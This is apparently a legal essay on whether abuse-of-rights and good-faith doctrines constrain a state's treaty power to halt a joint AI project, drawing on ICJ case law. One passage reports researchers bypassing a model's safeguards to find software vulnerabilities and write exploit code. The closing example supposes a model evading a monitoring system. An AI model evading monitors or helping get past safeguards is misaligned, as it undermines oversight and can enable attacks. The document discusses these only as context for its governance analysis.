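# Abuse of Rights and Good Faith as Limits on a State's Power to Halt a Joint AI Project

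## Joint AI projects, halt powers and the treaty law behind them

In a joint AI project, several governments together pay for, own and oversee the development of an advanced AI system. Some proposals would give a single member a halt power, which is the right to stop the system's training or operation whatever the other members want. States would acquire this power by treaty, and international law requires them to exercise treaty rights in good faith, meaning honestly, reasonably and in line with the treaty's purpose. A related and disputed doctrine, abuse of rights, forbids a state from using a genuine right arbitrarily or for the wrong purpose. The question is whether an international tribunal could later rule that a state had abused its right by ordering a halt.

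No joint AI project between states exists, and the closest to one is a European laboratory that has yet to open. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will pool public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement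 to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the agreement nor the call commits states to building an AI system together, so for now the halt power has to be studied without an actual case.

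### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill set out one of the most concrete designs for a joint AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. MacAskill uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but he attaches a plain-English draft treaty, which makes legal analysis of the plan possible.

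The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the makers of advanced chips depend on. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development. Members would agree not to train models above a set amount of computation elsewhere without the project's approval. This promise makes a halt more damaging to members, since a member whose joint run was stopped could not continue with a large run of its own without that approval.

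Votes are allocated by equity share. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that respect the project's limits 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no vote. Most matters need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote, and it does not list continuing a training run as a major decision. The other founders therefore seem to have no vote that could stop a run the United States wants to finish, subject to a general safety policy that two-thirds of the votes must approve. This is roughly as intended. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes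 the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions, which makes the plan easier for the United States to accept and limits bureaucracy.

Half of the project's data centres would stand on US territory, and MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. Voting rights would then do little to protect the other founders. He therefore wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can access. He would also encrypt the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He sets no such threshold for the switches, and the natural reading is that any one founder could use them.

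MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, he relays a milder variant in which each founder owns a share of the chips and may destroy its own share "if it thinks" that other countries are breaking the agreement. Work on treaties to restrain AI also discusses halts by a single state. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites proposals under which states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop development by withholding its key. His own analysis assumes that states lack this capacity. A power to halt alone protects a state against partners who break the agreement. It also serves safety, because a government that sees a dangerous result during a run can act on it without first assembling a majority.

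The draft treaty does not mention the switches, so it sets no conditions for using them and no limit on how long a stop may last. It also has no clause on disputes. Under the draft, a founder that used a switch would have no stated right to do so, and the others could point to its promise to contribute to the project. The only collective response in the text is to enforce the agreement, which counts as a major decision and needs a two-thirds vote. The United States could block that vote whenever the response was aimed at itself.

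### A government stop in June 2026

Governments already stop AI systems at short notice and with little explanation. On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from accessing either model. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, the company withdrew both models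 from everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

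Nearly all of this comes from the company affected by the order, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Outsiders cannot check because, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it and when operation may resume, so people drafting a halt clause for a joint project would find little to copy.

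The June directive is not a precedent for a claim of abuse, because it was one government's order to a company under its own jurisdiction and nobody tested it against a treaty. But a halt in a joint project might well leave a similar record: an immediate order on security grounds, a short or secret explanation, an affected party convinced that the danger was trivial, and a restart a few weeks later.

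### Treaty rights, good faith and tribunals

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. A treaty right is something the agreement entitles a state to do, or to have other states do for it. A halt power is a particularly strong right because using it changes what the other members must do. They must keep the run going until a halt is ordered, and then they must stop it. A halt power also differs from a right to leave the treaty. Under the general rules Finke quotes, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties, and if the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, it is normally not allowed. A state that halts a run is still a member, and its other promises still bind it, including any promise to help finish the work.

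Those rules on leaving come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties. Its Article 26 makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and obliges them to perform it in good faith. The article does not define good faith or mention rights. The word "perform" fits duties better, because a state performs its promise when it supplies chips, but it is less obvious that it performs anything when it stops a run. The usual answer is that the article covers rights as well, since a state could otherwise keep every promise to the letter and still undermine the agreement by the way it used its powers.

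Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any annexes. The interpreter also takes into account the parties' later agreements and practice in applying the treaty, and other rules of international law that apply between them. MacAskill's draft gives its purpose in the preamble as building "safe, secure and beneficial AGI", and defines "safe" partly by testing that minimises the risk of losing control of the system. If the draft had a halt clause with no stated purpose, a tribunal could infer from the preamble that the power existed for safety and not for bargaining over profits. It could also infer that the members had set out to build AGI, which counts against a permanent halt. The tribunal would not find MacAskill's own reason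 for the switches, the fear of an American takeover, in the treaty, because that appears only in his commentary.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. This matters less because the duty to perform treaties in good faith is older than the Convention, and international courts regard Article 31 as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

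International tribunals apply this law to disputes. The best known is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the main judicial organ of the United Nations, which has fifteen judges and decides contentious cases only between states. Others include arbitral tribunals, whose members the parties usually choose for a single case, and the panels that hear complaints under the trade treaties of the World Trade Organization. Unlike a national court, these tribunals can hear a case between states only if both have consented. States can consent after a dispute has begun, but a state that expects to lose has little reason to do so. In practice, therefore, much depends on whether the treaty has a jurisdiction clause, in which the parties agree in advance that a named court or tribunal may decide their disputes. A judgment formally binds only the states in the case, but tribunals rely heavily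 on earlier decisions, so rulings about fisheries, shrimp imports and dams are relevant to a hypothetical AI project.

### An invented halt

The following case is invented. It supplies the halt clause that MacAskill's draft lacks, and none of its states stands for a real one.

Ten founding members own an AI project together. Their treaty obliges them to cooperate in completing every approved training run. It also lets any founding member order a halt "if it considers" that continuing a run creates unacceptable danger. The project approves a run of 120 days. On day 80 a founding member, State A, orders a halt, citing danger, the only ground the clause recognises. The halt lasts 45 days. Idle chips, staff and power cost the project $20 million a day, or $900 million in all, and the run cannot end before day 165.

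Why A did it varies, and the case has four versions:

1. A's government sincerely believes that the run has become dangerous. It is mistaken.
2. A wants a larger share of the project's profits and uses the halt as leverage to get it. The danger is a pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one.
3. A has seen a real warning sign in the run. It also stands to gain commercially from the delay, and both considerations move it.
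4. A stops the run in a rival member's territory while an identical run continues at home.

The treaty, the order and the bill are the same in the first three versions, and only A's reasons differ. In the fourth, A has also treated two identical runs differently, which an outsider can see.

Suppose the other nine members believe that A has abused its right. They would need to establish five premises, and the failure of any one of them is enough to sink the claim or leave it without practical value:

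1. *Good faith limits the halt power.* A will reply that the treaty left the assessment of danger to A, and that a tribunal has no business asking whether A judged well or honestly.
2. *A breach can be identified.* There must be a legal test that tells an abusive halt from one that was merely wrong, and it has to cope with mixed motives like those in the third version.
3. *The breach can be proved.* Most of the evidence about why A acted lies in A's own ministries, and A may call it secret.
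4. *A court or arbitral tribunal can hear the case.* A must have consented, in the project's treaty or somewhere else.
5. *The court can order something useful.* The halt lasts 45 days, and a judgment that arrives years later cannot restart the run on day 81.

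## What good faith and abuse of rights mean, and whether either can be breached alone

State A's nine partners must first name the rule that A broke. "Good faith" is an incomplete answer, because international lawyers use the phrase for three different things. In *Principles as Sources of International Law (with Special Reference to Good Faith)*, Robert Kolb (2006) separates the three and thinks they have little to do with each other.

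Good faith is sometimes a state of mind. Kolb gives the example of a man who buys a collection of books without knowing that the seller stole them. Some legal systems protect the buyer because of his ignorance. A government that sincerely but wrongly believes a training run has become dangerous is in good faith in this sense. Kolb adds that a state's beliefs and intentions are seldom examined in international law, although an intention to harm matters in some kinds of abuse of rights.

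Elsewhere good faith is a legal standard that means roughly the same as "reasonableness". Judges use a standard to apply a general rule to particular facts, weighing the rule's purpose and the consequences of applying it. Honesty alone does not satisfy this standard. A minister who halted the run out of a sincere fear of catastrophe would still have acted unreasonably if the fear rested on a rumour that one call to the project's engineers would have dispelled.

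Kolb gives most weight to good faith as a general principle of law, a norm that can itself change what states owe each other. This principle stops a state from profiting from its own wrong, and it protects the purpose of a shared arrangement against a party that presses its own rights too far. It includes the prohibition of abuse of rights. It also protects expectations that a state has created in others. Kolb illustrates this with an 1843 arbitration about Portendick, a West African port under French control. A French minister had told the British ambassador that France had no intention of closing the port. Some months later, after local riots, France blockaded it without telling Britain, and British ships on their way there suffered losses. The arbitrator accepted that France had kept its right to close the port, but found against it because it should have given notice after such an assurance.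 A member that had promised its partners two days' warning of any halt would be in a similar position if it stopped a run without warning, even if it clearly had the right to stop it.

### Three forms of abuse

A state can abuse a right only if it has that right. If a state orders a halt when the treaty gives it no power to do so, it has acted without authority, and its partners can object on that ground without invoking abuse of rights. *Abuse of Rights* (Kiss, 2006), an encyclopaedia entry, describes three situations in which a state can abuse a right it does have, each involving injury to another state.

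| Form | What the state does | Does it need bad intent? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindering another's right | Uses its right in a way that stops another state from using its own | No | A member stops a shared run for 45 days to make a two-day inspection, and its partners lose their computing time |
| Misuse of power | Deliberately uses its right for an end other than the one the right exists to serve | Yes | A member stops the run to extract a larger share of the profits |
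| Arbitrary exercise | Uses its right arbitrarily and injures others, without clearly violating their rights | No | A member stops a run in a rival's territory and lets an identical run continue at home |

Kiss's typical cases of hindrance concern things that states share, such as migratory fish or the radio spectrum. Both sides have rights, so he balances them and finds abuse only if the injured state loses more than the acting state gains. This test is hard to apply to a halt. The project's loss is easy to count, at $20 million a day, but nobody knows how to put a value on a small chance of losing control of an AI system. If the danger was at all plausible, a tribunal would struggle to say that the project's loss was larger than the halting state's gain.

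The concept of misuse of power comes from domestic administrative law, where French lawyers call it *détournement de pouvoir*. Kiss makes intention part of it. The Australian legal scholar G. D. S. Taylor (1972), in *The Content of the Rule Against Abuse of Rights in International Law*, argues that intention is not always necessary. On his account, a state can pursue an improper purpose without realising it is improper, and it acts in bad faith only if it also knows that it is abusing its power. A state that gives one reason and acts on another has abused its power only if the hidden reason is improper. So a government that announced a software fault to conceal a more alarming danger would have lied to its partners, but it would not have abused its power to halt the project, because it still used that power for safety.

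Letizia Lo Giacco (2024), in *Exercising Discretion Against the General Interest*, defines bad faith more narrowly. In her view, it arguably requires malicious intent to harm the other party, and the absence of good faith alone is not enough. This difference could decide a case about leverage. A state that halts a run to improve its bargaining position knows that it is using a safety power for money, which is enough for Taylor. But it might not meet Lo Giacco's test, because the state may wish its partners no harm beyond the pressure it needs.

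A state can abuse a right by exercising it arbitrarily, whatever its motives. Kiss's examples are the arbitrary expulsion or expropriation of foreigners, where the state undoubtedly has the power but is accused of using it without adequate justification. If a state halted a joint AI project, its partners might prefer to plead this form of abuse, because they could point to the unequal treatment of two runs without knowing any minister's motives.

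### From private law to the Permanent Court

The doctrine of abuse of rights began in disputes between private persons. It developed as a denial of the old maxim that nobody harms another by using his own right. Kolb traces the doctrine to the Middle Ages, when jurists brought it under the principle of good faith. Most legal systems of continental Europe later applied it to people who used their rights maliciously.

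English law took another course. In *Bradford Corporation v. Pickles* (1895), a case Taylor cites, a landowner interfered with the water flowing under his land towards the city's reservoirs, and the city argued that he did so only to make it buy him out. The House of Lords held that if he had the right to do it, his motive made no difference. That ruling would strongly support a member that halted a run for leverage, but it is domestic law rather than international law. Kiss reports the argument that courts in common-law countries reach similar results under other names, through tort law and their control of public officials.

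The comparison matters because an international court can apply the prohibition without finding it in a treaty if most national systems contain it. In 1920 a committee of jurists drafted the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The statute would let judges apply "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" as well as treaties and custom. One committee member, Arturo Ricci-Busatti, gave the prohibition of abuse of rights as an example of such a principle.

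The Permanent Court looked for a duty behind an accusation of bad faith as early as 1926, in *Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia*. Poland complained that Germany had disposed of state property in the region after signing the Treaty of Versailles but before the treaty took effect. The Court found no misuse. Bin Cheng's *General Principles of Law as applied by International Courts and Tribunals* (1953) quotes its reasoning that the treaty, even once in force, would not have obliged Germany to keep the property, so Germany could not have offended against good faith by disposing of it earlier.

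France had such a duty in the *Free Zones* case (1932). It had to maintain zones free of customs duties next to the Swiss border, but it could still police the frontier. The Court warned that France must not put up a customs barrier "under the guise of a control cordon", though it would not presume that France would do so. Kiss points out that the judges did not use the doctrine to condemn a state in either case.

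Cheng turned these hints into a general account, in which abuse of rights is good faith applied to the use of rights. A state that has granted foreigners the right to fish in its waters may still pass laws to protect the fish, but it may not regulate so unreasonably that the grant becomes worthless. Similarly, a party that is free to leave a treaty at any time should not leave on learning that the other side is about to invoke it. When a state's assertion of a right "impinges on the field covered by [a] treaty obligation", Cheng writes, the state must exercise the right "bona fide, that is to say, reasonably". The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body adopted those words in *US–Shrimp* (1998), in a passage Kiss calls the clearest judicial formulation of the rule.

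The formula applies only when a state has a right and an obligation that cover the same subject. The fishing state, for example, has granted access and also makes the fishing laws. In the hypothetical case, A has promised to help complete the run but also has the right to stop it.

### The dispute over the doctrine's status

Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, made the broadest claims for the doctrine. In a 1933 book he argued that the community confers legal rights and cannot tolerate their antisocial use. In his view, a state abuses its right whenever it harms the general interest by sacrificing an important interest of others to a less important right of its own. Lauterpacht wanted a means of peaceful change in a world without a legislature, and his version would give judges great power. A tribunal that accepted it could weigh the value of finishing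 an AI system against that of A's caution and rule for whichever seemed greater.

Later supporters make weaker claims for the principle. Kiss concludes that international law on the whole prohibits abuse of rights, but concedes that not everyone accepts this outside the law of international institutions. Michael Byers, whom Lo Giacco quotes, observed in 2002 that the International Court of Justice had never unequivocally endorsed the principle, but had never rejected it either. The Court has since come somewhat closer to endorsing it. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the United States argued that Iran was abusing its rights under a treaty of friendship between them. The Court replied that it could accept this defence only on compelling evidence that Iran was using the rights for purposes other than those they were established to serve, to the detriment of the United States. This describes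 misuse of power, and the judges treated it as an available argument. However, the United States failed to prove it, and was using it as a defence against Iran's claims, whereas A's partners would be basing their own claim on it.

Some sceptics think the doctrine of abuse of rights is unnecessary. Georg Schwarzenberger, who wrote the foreword to Cheng's book, later became one of the doctrine's best-known critics. Kiss summarises the general objection, without saying who holds it, as being that whatever is sound in abuse of rights is already present in good faith, reasonableness or good neighbourliness, so the doctrine has no value as an independent rule. This may well be right, but it would not help A much. If A used a safety power for profit, a tribunal could still condemn it for acting unreasonably, without mentioning abuse of rights.

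Garibaldi (2021) makes a more damaging argument in *Abuse of rights in investment disputes*. He accepts that states must perform their obligations in good faith, but denies that a duty to exercise their rights in good faith follows from this. He reports that Jan Paulsson reached the same conclusion in *The Unruly Notion of Abuse of Rights* (2020). Garibaldi argues that an obligation specifies some conduct, and good faith only fills out what it already requires, whereas rights cover the large and unspecified range of things that international law leaves states free to do. A general duty of good faith over that whole range would restrict states' autonomy everywhere. He thinks states could still adopt such a duty.

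One reply is that Article 26, as Lo Giacco and most others read it, covers a treaty's powers as well as its duties. A better reply for A's partners is that a halt power falls outside the conduct Garibaldi wants to protect.

The members created that power by treaty, and without the treaty A would not have it. Taylor relies on a similar distinction when he discusses South Africa's mandate over South West Africa, now Namibia. The power to govern the territory was very wide, but it was conferred, and the mandate stated its purpose, the well-being of the inhabitants. South Africa therefore had to use the power for that purpose.

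Critics also complain that the doctrine is too vague to apply. Taylor wrote his article to answer them, drawing on how English courts control official discretion. Those courts may set aside a decision if the official acted on someone else's orders, followed a rigid policy, acted in bad faith, pursued an improper purpose, weighed the wrong factors or acted unreasonably. Taylor thought the first two grounds too specialised for general use. From the other four he derived a single rule, that no one may exercise a power for a reason contrary to the purposes for which international law contemplates its use. The reason may be one the state gave or one a tribunal infers.

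This rule is more precise than Lauterpacht's, but much narrower. It depends entirely on a state's reasons for acting, so it leaves out cases that depend only on the harm a state causes, including much of what Kiss calls hindering another's right. It also does not apply where the law lets a state act for any reason, as it would if a treaty said that any member may halt a run "at any time and for any reason". Some of Taylor's evidence is weak here because it comes from disputes between international organisations and their staff. He admits that no tribunal had condemned a state for pure unreasonableness in a case between states.

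Tribunals have occasionally found abuse. Kolb describes a 1902 case in which the head of customs at Ciudad Bolívar, in Venezuela, refused to let a trader named Ledour ship cattle to French Guiana. The arbitrators found that the refusal had nothing to do with animal health. Venezuela's president had intervened to protect private interests in a competing business, and the arbitrators held the state responsible. The case resembles a state halting a joint project for commercial reasons, but the victim was a private trader and the power to refuse the shipment came from national law.

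The Tacna-Arica arbitration of 1925 is closer in structure. Under a treaty, Chile administered a territory that Peru also claimed, pending a plebiscite on its future. Peru accused Chile of trying to frustrate the vote by driving Peruvians out. According to Taylor, the tribunal found bad faith only in Chile's discriminatory conscription of Peruvians into its army, which made them leave. Chile had used its power to govern in a way that conflicted with its duty to let the plebiscite happen.

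### Bad faith without a broken duty

Even if the tribunal agrees that A used its halt power in bad faith, A's partners must still show that A broke an obligation. In *Nicaragua v. Honduras* (1988), Honduras argued that good faith prevented Nicaragua from suing while regional peace talks continued. The International Court of Justice answered that good faith governs how states create and perform obligations, but "is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". The Court repeated that sentence in *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024).

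The Court's position in the Honduras case is hard to square with Kolb's view that good faith can itself be a source of obligation, but the facts of his examples make the two easier to reconcile. In the Portendick case, France had given an assurance, and the new duty to notify came from that assurance together with Britain's reliance on it. Good faith gave legal effect to France's assurance. Honduras could point to no comparable promise that the Court was willing to enforce.

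Even an express ban on abuse of rights may not support a claim on its own. Article 300 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to fulfil their duties in good faith and to exercise the rights the convention recognises "in a manner which would not constitute an abuse of right". In the *M/V Louisa* case (2013), Saint Vincent and the Grenadines relied on this article against Spain, which had detained a ship flying the Vincentian flag. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the convention, declined jurisdiction. Lo Giacco explains that Saint Vincent had not identified another provision of the convention to which it could tie the ban on abuse. The tribunal agreed with Spain that Article 300 applies only when a state abuses a right, jurisdiction or freedom that the convention recognises. Lo Giacco finds the same pattern in the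 European Convention on Human Rights. Article 18 forbids states to restrict rights for purposes other than the permitted ones, and since 1974 the Strasbourg institutions have applied it only together with another article.

Saint Vincent failed in *M/V Louisa* because it could not connect its complaint to a right in the convention. If the project's treaty contained a clause like Article 300, A's partners could avoid this problem by pointing to the halt power, which the same treaty recognises. The invented treaty has no such clause, so they need an obligation from another source.

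#### Ukraine v. Russia

The hardest precedent for claims of bad faith or abuse of rights is the International Court of Justice's judgment of 2 February 2024 in Ukraine's case against Russia. Russia had accused Ukraine of committing genocide in the Donbas. In February 2022 it recognised two breakaway territories there as states and then invaded, saying it aimed to prevent and punish that genocide. Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment. Ukraine argued that Russia had invented the genocide as a pretext, and that this abuse violated Russia's duties under the convention to prevent and punish genocide.

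At this early stage the judges assumed the facts that Ukraine alleged, without deciding whether the accusation was true, and asked whether those facts could amount to a breach of the convention. By twelve votes to four, they said no. Ukraine's complaint was that there had been no genocide to prevent, not that Russia had failed to prevent one, and the judges could not see how a false accusation of genocide broke a duty to prevent genocide. Even if Russia had acted in bad faith and on a pretext, that "would not in itself constitute a violation" of the two articles Ukraine relied on.

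The Court gave the same answer to the argument from abuse of rights. It agreed that a state acts against good faith if it invokes a treaty for a situation that clearly falls outside it, or deliberately misreads the treaty to justify its actions. A court will then reject the arguments the state bases on the treaty, but the state has not necessarily broken the treaty. The invasion might well violate the rules on the use of force, but those rules lie outside the Genocide Convention, and Russia had not consented to have the Court apply them in this case. Ukraine's separate request for a declaration that it had not committed genocide went forward.

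In *Opinion dissidente commune*, Julia Sebutinde and Patrick Robinson (2024), two of the four dissenters, thought that the majority had misunderstood good faith. In their view, the duty of good-faith performance in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention is an intrinsic part of every treaty, whether or not the treaty mentions it, so a state that performs a particular promise in bad faith breaks the treaty. They relied on a passage from the Court's 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube, according to which good faith obliges the parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in such a way that its purpose can be realised. The majority's paragraphs on good faith do not discuss that passage. The dissenters thought *Nicaragua v. Honduras* irrelevant because nobody wanted good faith to create a new duty. In their view, the duty to prevent genocide already existed, and good faith only specified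 how Russia had to carry it out.

They also objected that, as a result, a powerful state could invade a weak neighbour on a false charge of genocide, and the neighbour would have no claim under the convention the invader had exploited. They compared this to a court refusing to hear a case about a wounding because of the weapon used.

Lo Giacco criticises the ruling on different grounds. She treats abuse of rights as a doctrine that judges use to interpret other rules, particularly those that let a state choose its own means, rather than as a separate rule to which the states concerned must also consent. The convention requires states to prevent genocide but does not specify how. She argues that once the Court had jurisdiction over that duty, it could have considered at the next stage whether Russia had abused its freedom to choose the means.

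Ukraine's claim was novel because, as Catherine Drummond points out in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide*, no earlier applicant under the convention had brought a case without accusing the other state of committing genocide. Alexander Orakhelashvili, who had argued before the judgment that the claims should fail, thought that alleging abuse or bad faith was on its face different from alleging a violation of the treaty. He also saw a difficulty in Ukraine's position, because a duty to prevent genocide presupposes that a genocide is likely to happen, and Ukraine's whole case was that none was.

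The dissenters are more convincing about good faith in general, because the majority never explained why a duty to perform a treaty in good faith should fall outside the treaty. The majority's conclusion on the particular duty is easier to defend, because Russia's accusation, even if false, does not look like a breach of a promise to prevent genocide. The vote matters more to A's partners than the merits of the debate. Twelve judges stated the majority's view in general terms, it agrees with what the Court said in 1988, and a later tribunal would need a strong reason to depart from it.

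### The duty that an abusive halt has to defeat

A's partners therefore need to identify a duty that the halt defeated. The invented treaty contains one, since it obliges its members to cooperate in completing every approved run. Given that duty, the reasoning in *Ukraine v. Russia* begins to support the partners' case.

A would normally answer a complaint about the stoppage by arguing that it broke no promise, because the treaty's halt clause allowed it to order a halt even though it had promised to help finish the run. But if A invoked the clause abusively, then on the Court's own account the tribunal must dismiss the arguments that A bases on it. A then has no justification for the stoppage, but its promise to cooperate still stands, and it breached that promise by stopping the run for 45 days. Ukraine could not establish such a breach, because once the judges set aside Russia's excuse,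 they found no duty in the Genocide Convention that the invasion had broken.

If the treaty contained the halt clause without the duty to complete approved runs, the same halt might leave the partners with no claim. Even if they proved that A wanted money and cared nothing for safety, A could reply that it had never promised to keep the run going. Their best remaining argument would be that A had deprived the treaty of its object and purpose, which Kolb lists among the things that good faith forbids. A permanent halt might do that to a treaty for building AGI, but a 45-day delay probably would not.

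The duty also has to be reasonably definite. In *Ukraine v. Russia* the Court looked for "a specific obligation incumbent upon" the state. A promise to supply chips until a named run is complete would qualify. The promise to cooperate in completing approved runs probably would too, although A could argue about how much cooperation it requires. A preamble that welcomes international cooperation would not be specific enough. MacAskill's draft treaty has only the founders' promise to contribute to the project. A founder that kept paying its share while its kill switch kept the data centres idle could say that it had literally kept that promise. The others would have to argue that contributing to a project includes not disabling it.

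Even a definite duty can fail if the drafters word it badly. Suppose the treaty obliges members to complete every approved run "unless a member has ordered a halt". A could then argue that its order ended the duty whatever its motive, leaving nothing to breach. The partners would reply that the exception covers only a halt ordered for the purpose the treaty allows, and Article 31's requirement to interpret treaties in good faith supports that reading. Their claim would be stronger under a duty that continues during a halt, such as one to help establish whether the danger is real and to restart the run once it has passed.

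## Halt clauses that leave the judgment to the state

A can answer even a well-worded duty to finish a run by pointing to the words "if it considers" in the halt clause and saying that it did consider the run dangerous. Lawyers call this a self-judging clause because the state that relies on it also decides whether its condition is met. If that decision is final, the nine partners have no case, even with good evidence that A wanted money.

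International courts treat words that leave the judgment to the state as important. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether a security exception in a 1956 friendship treaty could excuse the mining of Nicaragua's harbours and a trade embargo. The exception covered measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court compared it with Article XXI of the GATT, the 1947 trade treaty, which allows a state to take action that "it considers necessary" for the same purpose. Because the friendship treaty had no such wording, the Court held that the United States was not the only judge of necessity. It found that neither the mining nor the embargo had been necessary.

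The Court reasoned the same way in *Oil Platforms* (2003), where it found that American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Gulf were not necessary either. Iran still lost, because the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce that its treaty with the United States protected. As in *Ukraine v. Russia*, the claimant could not win by defeating the other side's excuse without also showing that a duty had been broken.

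If A's clause had allowed a halt only where continuing a run "creates unacceptable danger", a tribunal could have heard experts and decided whether it did. The words "if it considers" seem to take that decision away from the tribunal. The 1986 judgment left open how much a court may still examine under such a clause, a question the Court did not have to decide until 2008.

### The Borrel file

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008) arose from the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge on loan to Djibouti's justice ministry. His charred body was found 80 kilometres from the capital in October 1995. Djibouti's investigators concluded that he had killed himself. French investigators came to suspect murder, and a former officer of the presidential guard implicated several Djiboutians, including the man who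 later became president. Djibouti carried out three French requests for help under a convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters and let French investigators into presidential premises. In November 2004 it opened a new inquiry and asked France for its 35-volume case file.

The convention, signed in 1986, obliged each state to give the other "the widest measure" of assistance. But Article 2(c) allowed a state to refuse a request if it "considers" that carrying it out is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. In February 2005 Sophie Clément, the French judge in charge of the investigation, refused to hand over the file. She explained in an internal note, which Djibouti did not see, that the file contained intelligence documents the ministries had declassified for her use, and that handing it over would give those documents to a foreign political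 authority and endanger French agents. In June the French ambassador wrote, without giving a reason, that France was "not in a position to comply".

Djibouti first argued that France had promised to send the file. In January 2005, a senior French justice ministry official wrote that he had asked for all steps to be taken to deliver a copy by the end of February. The Court accepted that this letter might have led Djibouti to think that only formalities remained. But it found no commitment, partly because French law left the decision to the investigating judge and Djibouti knew this. Assurances are therefore less valuable than the Portendick arbitration might suggest. If A's science minister told the partners that A would not stop the run, but they knew that only A's security council could decide, they might be unable to rely on the minister's assurance. The Court also rejected the argument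 that France owed Djibouti the same help it had received from Djibouti, because the convention required each state to assess each request separately.

The judges agreed with France that Article 2(c) gave it "a very considerable discretion", but held that France still had to use that discretion in good faith. They applied the duty as stated in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, although neither state had joined that convention. A decision made under a self-judging clause is therefore still open to review, and A could not end the case merely by citing the words "if it considers".

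The Court's review was light. It asked whether the right French authority had made the decision and whether the reasons given were of a kind Article 2 allows. It quoted six sentences from Judge Clément's note, observed that the note did not make clear why she could not have sent part of the file, and found that her reasons fell within the clause. It did not ask how much harm the documents could do. It also did not look for evidence that she believed what she had written, though it later described France as having invoked its reasons "in good faith".

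A would pass this test if a memorandum written before the halt described a danger in the run, and would fail if the memorandum discussed only profit shares. A government that halted the run for money but kept that motive out of its papers would probably pass too, so the test is better for detecting careless pretexts than well-prepared ones.

#### The duty to give reasons

Djibouti did win on one point. Article 17 of the convention required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the Court found unanimously that France had not done so. France argued that Djibouti knew the grounds anyway, but the Court held that a state does not meet this duty when the other side learns the reasons from the press or from documents produced in the lawsuit. A letter that only cited Article 2(c) would not have been enough either, because France owed "some brief further explanation". An explanation lets the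 refusing state show its good faith and may help the other state change its request to avoid the problem.

The same points apply to a halt. The project's engineers cannot learn what to fix from a two-line order citing "unacceptable danger". If A had to give reasons and explained, for example, that it had seen the model evade a monitoring system, the engineers could investigate and perhaps restart the run within days. However, the invented treaty contains no duty to give reasons, and the Court based France's duty on an express article.

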